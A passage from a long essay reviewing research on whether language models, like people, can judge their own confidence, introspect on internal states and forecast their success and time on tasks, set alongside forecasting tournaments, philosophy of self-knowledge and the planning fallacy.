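| Claude Sonnet | did not take part | 2.15, then 1.44 | 1.08, then 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | did not take part | 2.50, then 2.07 | 3.98, then 3.64 |

Cash and colleagues conclude that people generally learn about their own performance by doing a task, while most of the models do not. They suggest that people notice cues like how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience. But people's self-assessments clearly improved only for the sketches. The improvement was borderline for the university questions and absent for popular culture, while Claude Haiku's self-assessments improved on both.

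A simpler explanation may be that people become humbler after a difficult task, without learning much about how they did. People's average estimates fell after all three tasks, and Haiku's fell after both of its tasks, while those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet rose every time. People's first estimates were too high for the sketches and the university questions, so lowering them made them more accurate. On popular culture, people's first estimates were about right, but they still lowered them to 9.7 out of 22, although tossing a coin would get 11 right on average. If people had learned something about how they did, those who did badly should have lowered their estimates more than those who did well.

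### Which answers to trust

Cash and colleagues also measured sensitivity, using AUROC. When they pooled everyone's answers, models scored higher than people in six of 14 comparisons, and people never scored higher. But when they calculated AUROC for each participant and averaged the results, models and people each scored higher in four comparisons.

Pooling puts people at a disadvantage because they use confidence scales differently from one another. Suppose Ann rates her right answers 60% and her wrong ones 50%, while Ben rates his 90% and 80%. Each has a perfect AUROC of 1. But in a pooled list, Ben's wrong answers rank above Ann's right ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.75 if the two have the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong ones. A model tends to use the scale similarly across runs, so pooling usually affects models less. The separate figures are therefore fairer,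 and they show no overall winner.

Steyvers and Peters also point out that the study didn't correct AUROC for accuracy. On the popular culture questions, people got 52% right, when guessing would have given them 50%. Someone who is guessing can't tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones, so people's AUROC of 0.55 on those questions is weak evidence about their self-knowledge. But low accuracy can't fully explain their low AUROC, because Gemini got only 45% right and still had an AUROC of 0.62.

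The choice of tasks matters too. People have practised recognising drawings all their lives, whereas chatbots had only recently learned to read images. The popular-culture questions suited the models better because they covered facts found across a wide range of web pages. Cash and colleagues also point out that they compared average people with chatbots good enough to reach the market, and that a hundred conversations with one chatbot are less independent than interviews with a hundred people. They used free versions available between late 2023 and March 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these with much better models.

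### Two comparisons with newer models

*MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, tested 12 leading models and 460 people on seven tasks covering monitoring, acting on the result, and learning from feedback. Most models gave useful confidence ratings but failed to act on them, and only one was well calibrated and also bet sensibly on its answers. Some highly accurate models routinely approved their own mistakes.

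People also failed to act on what they knew, but they were loss-averse, while the models were overconfident. Loss-averse people care more about losing an amount than about winning it. A loss-averse person might be 70% sure of her answer and still refuse an even bet on it, although she would gain an average of 40p per pound staked. She may know how likely she is to be right. Her mistake is in control, and a researcher who looked only at her bets could wrongly conclude that she lacked confidence.

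People's one clear advantage was noticing when a question needed clarifying. If someone says "book us a table for Friday", a good assistant asks how many people are coming and where they want to eat. This skill is an important part of knowing what one doesn't know, and a model can lack it even if it is well calibrated on trivia. One possible reason for the models' weakness is that most of the tests developers use give no marks for asking a question. Petrova and colleagues don't give the size of the difference in their summary, so it could be small or large.

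Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, compared eight models with 69 people. On the confidence task, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was about 0.2 for people and ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for the models. This is weak evidence in favour of the models. The human figure comes from only 125 answers, so the true correlation could easily be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.4. Each model answered only 24 questions, so its figure is even less certain.

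The people were also unusual. Oliveira recruited them through LinkedIn, academic groups and contacts in AI, and 97% had a degree. The scoring of the confidence task had a reliability of 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Oliveira had predicted that more educated people would do better, but they didn't. He warns against using the test to compare people with AI systems, and its results can't support either side of the question.

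### Learning from feedback

Steyvers and Peters see several similarities between people and language models. Both tend to be overconfident, and they roughly agree on what percentage a word such as "likely" stands for. They may also arrive at confidence in a similar way. Researchers can judge a model's confidence by how consistent its repeated answers are, and according to one psychological theory, people feel sure when the answers they think of consistently agree.

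But people and models seem to learn differently. Feedback can make people better calibrated, though Steyvers and Peters find no evidence that it makes them more sensitive. Further training can improve both calibration and sensitivity in a language model. The main evidence on people's sensitivity comes from tasks such as judging what they see, so feedback might still improve their sensitivity on other tasks.

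Training a model also differs from giving a person feedback. A weather forecaster checks yesterday's forecast and adjusts today's. A model improves when its developer trains it on thousands of graded questions, as Damani and colleagues did, which can give it far more feedback than a forecaster gets. After release it can get far less, because it may never receive information about which of its answers were wrong. If a user corrects it, the correction usually lasts only for that conversation, unless the software running the model saves it.

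What a model learns also carries over unevenly to other tasks. In experiments that Steyvers and Peters describe, models learned to give better confidence ratings, and part of the improvement extended to other subjects and types of question. But it didn't help them with the closely related task of saying which of two questions they were more likely to get right. A person who could do only one of these would seem very odd. In people, some of the processes behind metacognition appear to serve perception, memory and reasoning alike, while others are specific to one of them. Nobody has yet tested models thoroughly enough to say whether they have anything similar.

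### Forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for the same kinds of future events. The people include superforecasters, who are among the best-calibrated human forecasters. Philip Tetlock's research team identified them as the most accurate of thousands of volunteers in a tournament that began in 2011.

Until recently, superforecasters were clearly ahead of AI models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 has a score of 0.101 (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that models would catch up in November 2026. They did so sooner, according to its July 2026 report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which lists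 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

The human scores in this comparison are old, however, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare those predictions with answers to later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but its objection is fair. Some of the questions also suit machines, because answering them mostly involves looking up a lot of data.

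The forecasting website Metaculus provides a more recent human baseline by comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with AI systems every season. In the latest results, from December 2026, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A difference that small could easily be luck. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The scale is logarithmic, so a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question is like giving 61% to something that then happens when the other side gave it 50%. For a 0.26-point lead, the other side would have given it 60.8%.

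The best individual people are still slightly ahead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, though the number of people in the top ten fell from nine to six in one season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

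These results concern ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Planners also need conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) lists these as a remaining challenge in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

Equal scores also don't prove equal calibration. Both tournaments use scores that combine calibration with sensitivity, so a less calibrated forecaster can match a better calibrated one by being better informed.

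Even perfect calibration in a tournament would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the forecasts are about the world. Someone who gives a one in six chance of rolling a six is perfectly calibrated about the die but has learned nothing about herself. A model can also be about as well calibrated as a prediction market by copying the market's prices, without being able to assess its own abilities. On questions from prediction markets, GPT-4.5 had access to the current market price, and Good Judgment notes that the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

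Forecasting involves some self-assessment. A forecaster who disagrees with the market has to decide whether she knows something others have missed or has made a mistake, and her score depends partly on how often she gets this right. But the score also depends on how much she knows about subjects such as elections and interest rates. A tournament could test self-knowledge more directly by asking people and bots to predict their own score on each question, then checking whether they predict their scores more accurately than a rival who has seen their past forecasts.

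## Whether a model's confidence is knowledge of itself

The comparison with a rival matters because a model can give good confidence ratings without knowing anything about itself. A language model that has read thousands of quizzes can learn which kinds of question people usually get wrong, and state lower confidence when asked to name the mayor of Lyon in 1911 than when asked to name the capital of France.

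Suppose a quiz has 50 easy questions, of which a model gets 80% right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 20% right. If the model states 80% confidence on every easy question and 20% on every hard one, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.8. Those are good results, but an outsider who knew only how similar models usually do on such questions could have given the same confidence levels.

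Under Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test, a self-report shows privileged access only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. For a language model, the outsider is usually another model with the same evidence about the first.

A model's correct report about itself can be misleading. In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a language model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that such a report counts as introspection only if the model does better than another model that sees the same prompt and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that the reports followed the style of the sentence. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting.

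### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not given. For example, they asked what the second letter of a model's reply would be if it were told to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new kinds of question.

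| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. Even with more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from another model, without telling it how its predictions should change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

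The advantage was limited to short answers. When models predicted the main character of a story they would write, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models worked out the answer internally and then read off the letter, which would explain why they failed on long replies. An outsider can't do this as well because its own answers would be different. This is privileged access of a sort, but a model could have it without being able to monitor how well its thinking is going.

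Another problem is that the outsider might do worse simply because it is a very different model, as Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) pointed out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They therefore compared models with close relatives, including copies that differed only in their random starting point before training.

Researchers gave 21 models pairs of sentences that differed slightly, one grammatical and one not. They measured the probability each model assigned to each sentence and also asked it which sentence was better English. If a model could consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should have matched its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model. They did not, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result.

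These findings are compatible. Song and colleagues tested models without any special training, and Binder and colleagues' models could hardly predict their own behavior before training either. Training may have taught those models to use information they already had.

Neither study tested whether models know which of their answers are right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large models to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers more accurately than Llama did, which suggests that being a stronger model mattered more than having written the answers.

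Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a reason such tests can miss real self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Overall, the other model's activity was about as useful. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a sign that one model knew the answer was usually a sign that the other did too.

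The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activity now gave better predictions, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. It gave no advantage on maths problems. This makes sense because the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem itself, while knowing a fact depends on what a particular model has stored.

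*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates self-knowledge from question difficulty by comparing two answers to the same question. Once the study accounted for difficulty, a model's internal activity early in its reasoning added little to predictions of whether an answer was right across different questions, but it still helped to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

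But a probe is an outside program, and the model may not use what the probe finds, just as a blood test can reveal an infection that the patient can't feel. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore proposes checking whether the same internal computation produces both a model's decision and its report about that decision.

Other recent results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether two 8-billion-parameter models could predict how changes to a prompt would alter their behaviour, and found that other models given the same training predicted it just as well. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that when a model's behaviour drifted during training, its descriptions of itself followed the change, even though the descriptions it was trained on stayed the same. That is hard to explain if the model was only repeating what it had learned.

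### Acting on confidence

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by adapting tests used on animals, such as one that lets monkeys decline a memory test. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or hands it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The aim is for the team to get as many right answers as possible, so the model should hand over the questions it is least likely to get right.

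Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, and checked whether they kept the ones they had got right. He controlled for general difficulty using each question's subject and length and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, he also used their own estimates of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between getting a question right and keeping it was at most 0.3 for each of the 17 models. The correlation between keeping a question and the model's initial certainty, measured by its answer probabilities, reached nearly 0.5.

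Models therefore seemed to use some information about their own confidence, but they often relied as much on how hard a question looked. Several passed on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. The test can't rule out clues to difficulty that Ackerman didn't think of.

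In his Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed reliably, the model had to work out what it would have said. He compared this with telling the model that its earlier answer had been lost, since models sometimes change their answers anyway. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Three OpenAI models did well enough on both sets of questions that random choices, deliberately implausible choices and added randomness could not explain their results.

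Researchers at Anthropic have found an internal signal that could help with such decisions. In the 2025 study that showed Claude 3.5 Haiku planning a rhyme, they also asked it which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then asked about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. The model had internal features that made it decline to answer by default. Jordan's name activated features for familiar people, which suppressed this default, and the model answered "basketball". It declined to answer about Batkin. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar people while asking about Batkin, the model said he played chess.

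This is better evidence than a probe gives, because changing the signal changed what the model did. But the signal shows that a name is familiar, and the model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to stop it from declining to answer.

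### Noticing implanted concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested introspection by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. Anthropic first released the study in October 2025. Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produced in a model and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the result to the model's activity while telling it, in a prompt, that researchers might inject thoughts into its mind and asking whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

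At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't infer the injection from its own words. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

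In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended and explain why it had used that word. The model apparently checked its earlier internal state to decide whether the word was its own.

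Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable answers, depending on where in the network they injected the concept, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Right guesses tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

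The model was also suggestible. At one setting, an injection led it to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. But it reported injected thoughts more often than this, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection was real.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubted that the models were detecting injections in particular. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead wrote something like "You are obsessed with bread" in the prompt. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell manipulated text from an injected thought, so they could have been responding to anything unusual.

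Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is not enough for full introspection, because the model must represent its own state as a state. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number gets too high. The program could be very accurate without having any concept of itself.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) makes it less likely that the injected concept simply pushes a model into saying a related word. The researchers stopped the injection before asking the question, and had the model answer with a number from a shuffled list of concepts. Its answers still carried information about which concept they had injected. But the study's explanation doesn't assume that the model represents its own state, since a later step might just read what the injection left behind.

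Training can make detection much more reliable. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a trained model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of new concepts, with no false claims. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that researchers could train a model to name an injected "pain" state perfectly. Without that training, the state could still change the model's behaviour, but the model reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points.

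None of these experiments directly tests confidence. A model that detects an implanted thought about bread may still fail to detect when it is guessing.

### How people know their own minds

The same doubts apply to people. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that when people feel they know an answer they can't quite remember, they are inferring this from cues, such as how much comes to mind and how easily, rather than looking into memory and finding the answer there. In a 1993 study, he had people memorise strings of four letters, later recall as many of the letters as they could, and then rate how likely they were to recognise the full string. The more letters they came up with, the more confident they were, even when the letters were wrong.

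Most of the letters people recalled were right, so this cue was usually reliable, but it can mislead. Someone may wrongly feel sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the name comes to mind quickly. Claude's mistake about Karpathy looks similar, since the name was familiar even though the model didn't know the answer.

Inferring something from cues can still involve privileged access, if other people can't observe the cues. An observer can time how long someone takes to answer, but can't feel how easily the answer came. But these private cues don't always give a person the advantage. In 1986, Thomas Nelson and colleagues asked people how likely they were to recognise answers that they had failed to recall. The share of other people who had recalled each answer predicted recognition better than the person's own feeling did. Researchers now test language models with the same kind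 of comparison between self-prediction and outside prediction.

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn what they think by interpreting themselves, with the same ability they use to interpret others. They have more evidence about themselves, including their inner speech, mental images and feelings. One of his main reasons is that people invent explanations without realising it. In experiments with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, researchers showed the word "walk" to the hemisphere that could not speak. One patient got up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke, which apparently felt to him like an ordinary explanation.

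People may still know themselves better than observers do. In the experiment on imaginary homes by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, people knew their own priorities better than observers who had seen all their choices. In a study of language models that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-5 was about as good as people at explaining how it had weighed different factors, but GPT-4o was not.

Other philosophers think some self-knowledge is direct. Tyler Burge points out that if someone thinks "I am now thinking that water is wet", having the thought makes it true. Brie Gertler argues that a person who attends to a pain can be aware of the pain itself, without inferring it. Even if both are right, these examples concern thoughts and sensations that a person is having now, so they don't show that she can tell directly whether something she remembers is correct.

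In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans described how a person can know her own beliefs without looking inward. If someone asks her whether she believes there will be a third world war, she thinks about armies, treaties and governments, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. If she concludes that there will, she can say that she believes it. An observer who considered the same question would learn only what the observer believes.

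Binder and colleagues explain self-prediction similarly. The model works out its answer to a question and then reports something about that answer. This can give it an advantage over an outsider even if it never examines its own state. But Evans's method is a poor way to find mistakes. Someone who considers whether Sydney is the capital of Australia may correctly conclude that she believes it is, even though the capital is Canberra.

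### Feelings and concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust distinguishes two kinds of metacognition. In the feeling-based kind, someone judges how her thinking is going by a sense of ease, effort or familiarity, and carries on or stops accordingly. She doesn't need to think about beliefs or memory to do this. Proust thinks monkeys that decline tests have this kind. In the concept-based kind, she applies ideas about minds to herself, as when she thinks, "I'm bad at remembering dates, so I should check this one."

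For a language model, "feeling-based" can only mean that a signal about the model's own processing guides its behavior. This doesn't settle whether the model feels anything.

| What the model does | Could it show feeling-based metacognition? | Could it show concept-based metacognition? |
|---|---|---|
| Passes difficult questions to a teammate | Yes, if an internal signal of doubt guides the choice | Yes, if it thinks "I'm weak at chemistry", but it doesn't need to |
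| Declines to answer about an unfamiliar name | Yes, since a familiarity signal affects the answer | No, since it needs no concept of knowledge |
| Predicts a letter in its own answer | No, since it can just work out the answer | Only if it represents the answer as its own |
| Reports an implanted concept | Yes, if it registers that something is unusual | Yes, if it represents its own state as a thought |
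| States that it is 70% confident | Yes, if the number comes from an internal signal | Yes, if it draws on beliefs about its own abilities |

The evidence for feeling-based metacognition is stronger, mainly because researchers switched on Claude's familiarity signal and saw its behaviour change. Concept-based metacognition is harder to establish in a language model than in a person, because the model was trained on many descriptions of people examining their own minds and can imitate them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that models do more than imitate. It identified internal components that affect whether a model reports a change to its state and where it says the change occurred. But these components could work like Singh and colleagues' simple program, without the model having any concept of its own mind.

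### Knowing without knowing that one knows

A person with excellent access to her own mind might still not know which of her beliefs count as knowledge. In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford imagined a man called Jean who insists he knows no English history. When someone persuades him to guess, he correctly says that Elizabeth I died in 1603. He had learned the date years earlier and forgotten learning it. Radford thought Jean knew the date without knowing that he knew it.

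On the opposite view, called the KK principle, anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. Jaakko Hintikka defended it in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) for knowledge in a strong sense, which Jean presumably lacks. Timothy Williamson argued against it in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), using the example of someone looking at a distant tree. Suppose Anna sees one that is 600 inches (about 15 metres) tall.

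1. Anna can't see the difference between heights that are one inch apart. So if the tree were 301 inches tall, she wouldn't know that it wasn't 300, and the same goes for any other two neighbouring heights.
2. Anna knows this about her eyesight.
3. She knows that the tree isn't 300 inches tall, because it is obviously much taller.
4. If the KK principle is true, she also knows that she knows this.
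5. She can therefore work out that the tree isn't 301 inches tall, because if it were, she wouldn't know that it wasn't 300. So now she knows that it isn't 301 inches tall.
6. She can repeat steps 4 and 5 for 302 inches, 303 inches and so on. After 300 rounds, she knows that the tree isn't 600 inches tall.

But the tree is 600 inches tall, and nobody can know something false. At least one assumption must be wrong, and Williamson rejects the KK principle.

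Some philosophers think the argument fails at another step. In 2009, Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré replied that step 1 is about what Anna can know by sight, whereas in step 5 she learns something by reasoning. If so, she can't use step 1 again in the next round, and the argument stops. Others doubt that such a long chain of reasoning still gives Anna knowledge. If each round had a 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that all 300 were sound would be only 74%. Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow have also defended the KK principle using an idea like Evans's. If Anna can find out whether she knows something by considering the thing itself, knowing it may be enough for her to know that she knows it.

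Williamson's underlying idea is that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose Anna knows that the tree is at least a certain height only if this would still be true of a tree 20 inches shorter. She can then know that it is at least 580 inches tall. To know that she knows this, she would still have to know it if the tree were 20 inches shorter, and she wouldn't. Each further level of knowing costs another 20 inches, so the greatest minimum height she can know at level n is

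600 − 20n inches

At level 1, she knows the tree's height is at least some number, and at level 2 she knows that she knows it. She can therefore know that the tree is at least 570 inches tall, but she can't know that she knows it, because at level 2 the limit is 560 inches.

This argument depends on a disputed account of knowledge, but there is a simpler reason to doubt that anyone can assess herself perfectly. Someone who could always tell when her answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong could switch to the other answer and always be right. So anyone who still gets such questions wrong must miss some of her mistakes or notice them too late to change her answer. This applies to people as much as to language models, so a model's failure to notice some of its mistakes doesn't show that it lacks self-knowledge.

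## Judging one's own chances on long tasks

Anyone choosing between plans has to estimate how likely she is to carry each one out and how long it will take. Making these estimates requires foresight and some knowledge of her own abilities, and people are often bad at it.

### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* defines it as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have overrun. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. They also predicted how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 49 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

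Hospitals often schedule operations using surgeons' own estimates of how long the surgery will take. *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* points out that underestimates can lead to longer waits for patients and overtime pay for staff.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people planning a task rely on information about the task itself, such as how many chapters the thesis has, and ignore how long similar tasks took. Psychologists call these the inside view and the outside view.

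Kahneman's own team underestimated how long it would take to write a school textbook in Israel in the 1970s. The members guessed between a year and a half and two and a half years, but the book took eight. After hearing the guesses, Kahneman asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how other teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

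Buehler and colleagues found support for this explanation. Students who thought aloud while predicting mostly described how the work would go and rarely mentioned past projects. When they explained past delays, they blamed one-off causes. Their optimism disappeared when the researchers made them work out how their past experience applied to the new task. People who predicted someone else's completion time overestimated it.

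*Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* describes a rival explanation, which is that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were. Correcting those memories is one of the few methods that have made predictions more accurate. A written record of past tasks should help under either explanation.

### Reference-class forecasting

In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and two colleagues compared the planned and final costs of 258 transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for railways and 20% for roads, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. By 2023, Flyvbjerg had data on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, and only 8.5% of them had met both budget and schedule.

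The planning fallacy can't explain all of this. Flyvbjerg thinks promoters often deliberately understate a project's cost to get it approved, in which case they may know what it will really cost.

Reference-class forecasting uses records of past projects to correct a new estimate. In 2004, planners applied this method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, which had a basic estimate of £255 million. They compared the line with past rail projects, half of which had gone over budget by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%.

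- For an even chance of staying within budget, the line needed £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million.
- For an 80% chance, it needed £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

The promoters had added 25% for contingencies, which brought the total to about £320 million. That margin would have been too small for more than half of the past projects.

The answer depends on which past projects the planners choose. A fifth of road schemes had overrun by more than 32%, so treating the tram as a road scheme would have put the safer budget at only £337 million.

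### Agents' forecasts of their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked language models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model was overconfident, but most gave somewhat higher chances to the tasks they could solve.

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine paid jobs, which it could accept or decline. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them, and accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average. After each job it took, the model was told whether it had succeeded. By the ninth offer, all the models were still overconfident, but some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were making money because they had started to decline more of the jobs they were less sure about. They had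 hardly improved at telling which jobs they could do.

Given the chances they stated, the models' decisions were roughly rational. They chose badly mainly because those chances were too high.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs, using up to 70 tool calls on each, and estimated their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that succeeded, but it also rose slowly in runs that failed, so their estimates were less accurate in the later steps than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

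In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent, running on the same model, estimate the chances of success on 100 harder software tasks. It made one estimate before the work began, when it could read the existing code but not run it, and another after reviewing the finished solution.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
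|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasts were, if anything, less informative after the agent had seen the solution, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Opus's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, going from overconfident to underconfident. Its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

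Two other studies found that models were too optimistic early in a task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a Qwen model doing long web searches was 77% confident on average at the halfway point, but only 31% of its runs succeeded. Its confidence predicted the outcome well only near the end, when stopping a run would save little. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models first forecast near-complete success, then gradually lowered their forecasts towards the actual result.

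Newer models do much harder work but are still overconfident. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a leading model estimated its chance of success on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis at 62% on average, but solved only nine of them (10%). Its estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80% to 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated at 50% to 59%. However, its Brier score of 0.35 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

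The broadest recent test is *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, each made eight attempts at 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with 4 to 18 hours for each attempt. The models could test their work on some example cases, but the final score came from hidden ones. When the researchers asked the models to forecast the hidden scores from the logs of their runs, every model's forecasts were too high, by 21 points out of 100 on average. The models also gave ranges they were 80% sure contained the score, but only 55% of the ranges did.

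The agents were better at comparing their own attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. Their main error was overestimating how well their work would do on new cases. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, but the agents had expected a drop of only 5.5 points.

### Forecasts of time and effort

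AI agents usually overestimate how long they will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave models 68 tasks that took them between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's estimates were typically six times too high. When asked which of two tasks would take longer, GPT-5 was right about only two of the 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. Garikaparthi thinks models learn from their training data how long tasks take people but have no experience of their own speed.

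The errors in time forecasts are smaller for newer agents on longer tasks. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared three agents' forecasts of how long 222 tasks would take them with the time each agent took in a separate run.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% |
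| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% |

In a preliminary study, Sol estimated that a skilled professional would need about three times as long as it would, so the agents weren't simply quoting human times. After a run, agents could say fairly accurately how long it had taken, but mainly because the record contained timestamps. When the researchers removed these and other clues, Sol's estimates went from nearly exact to wrong by a factor of more than five.

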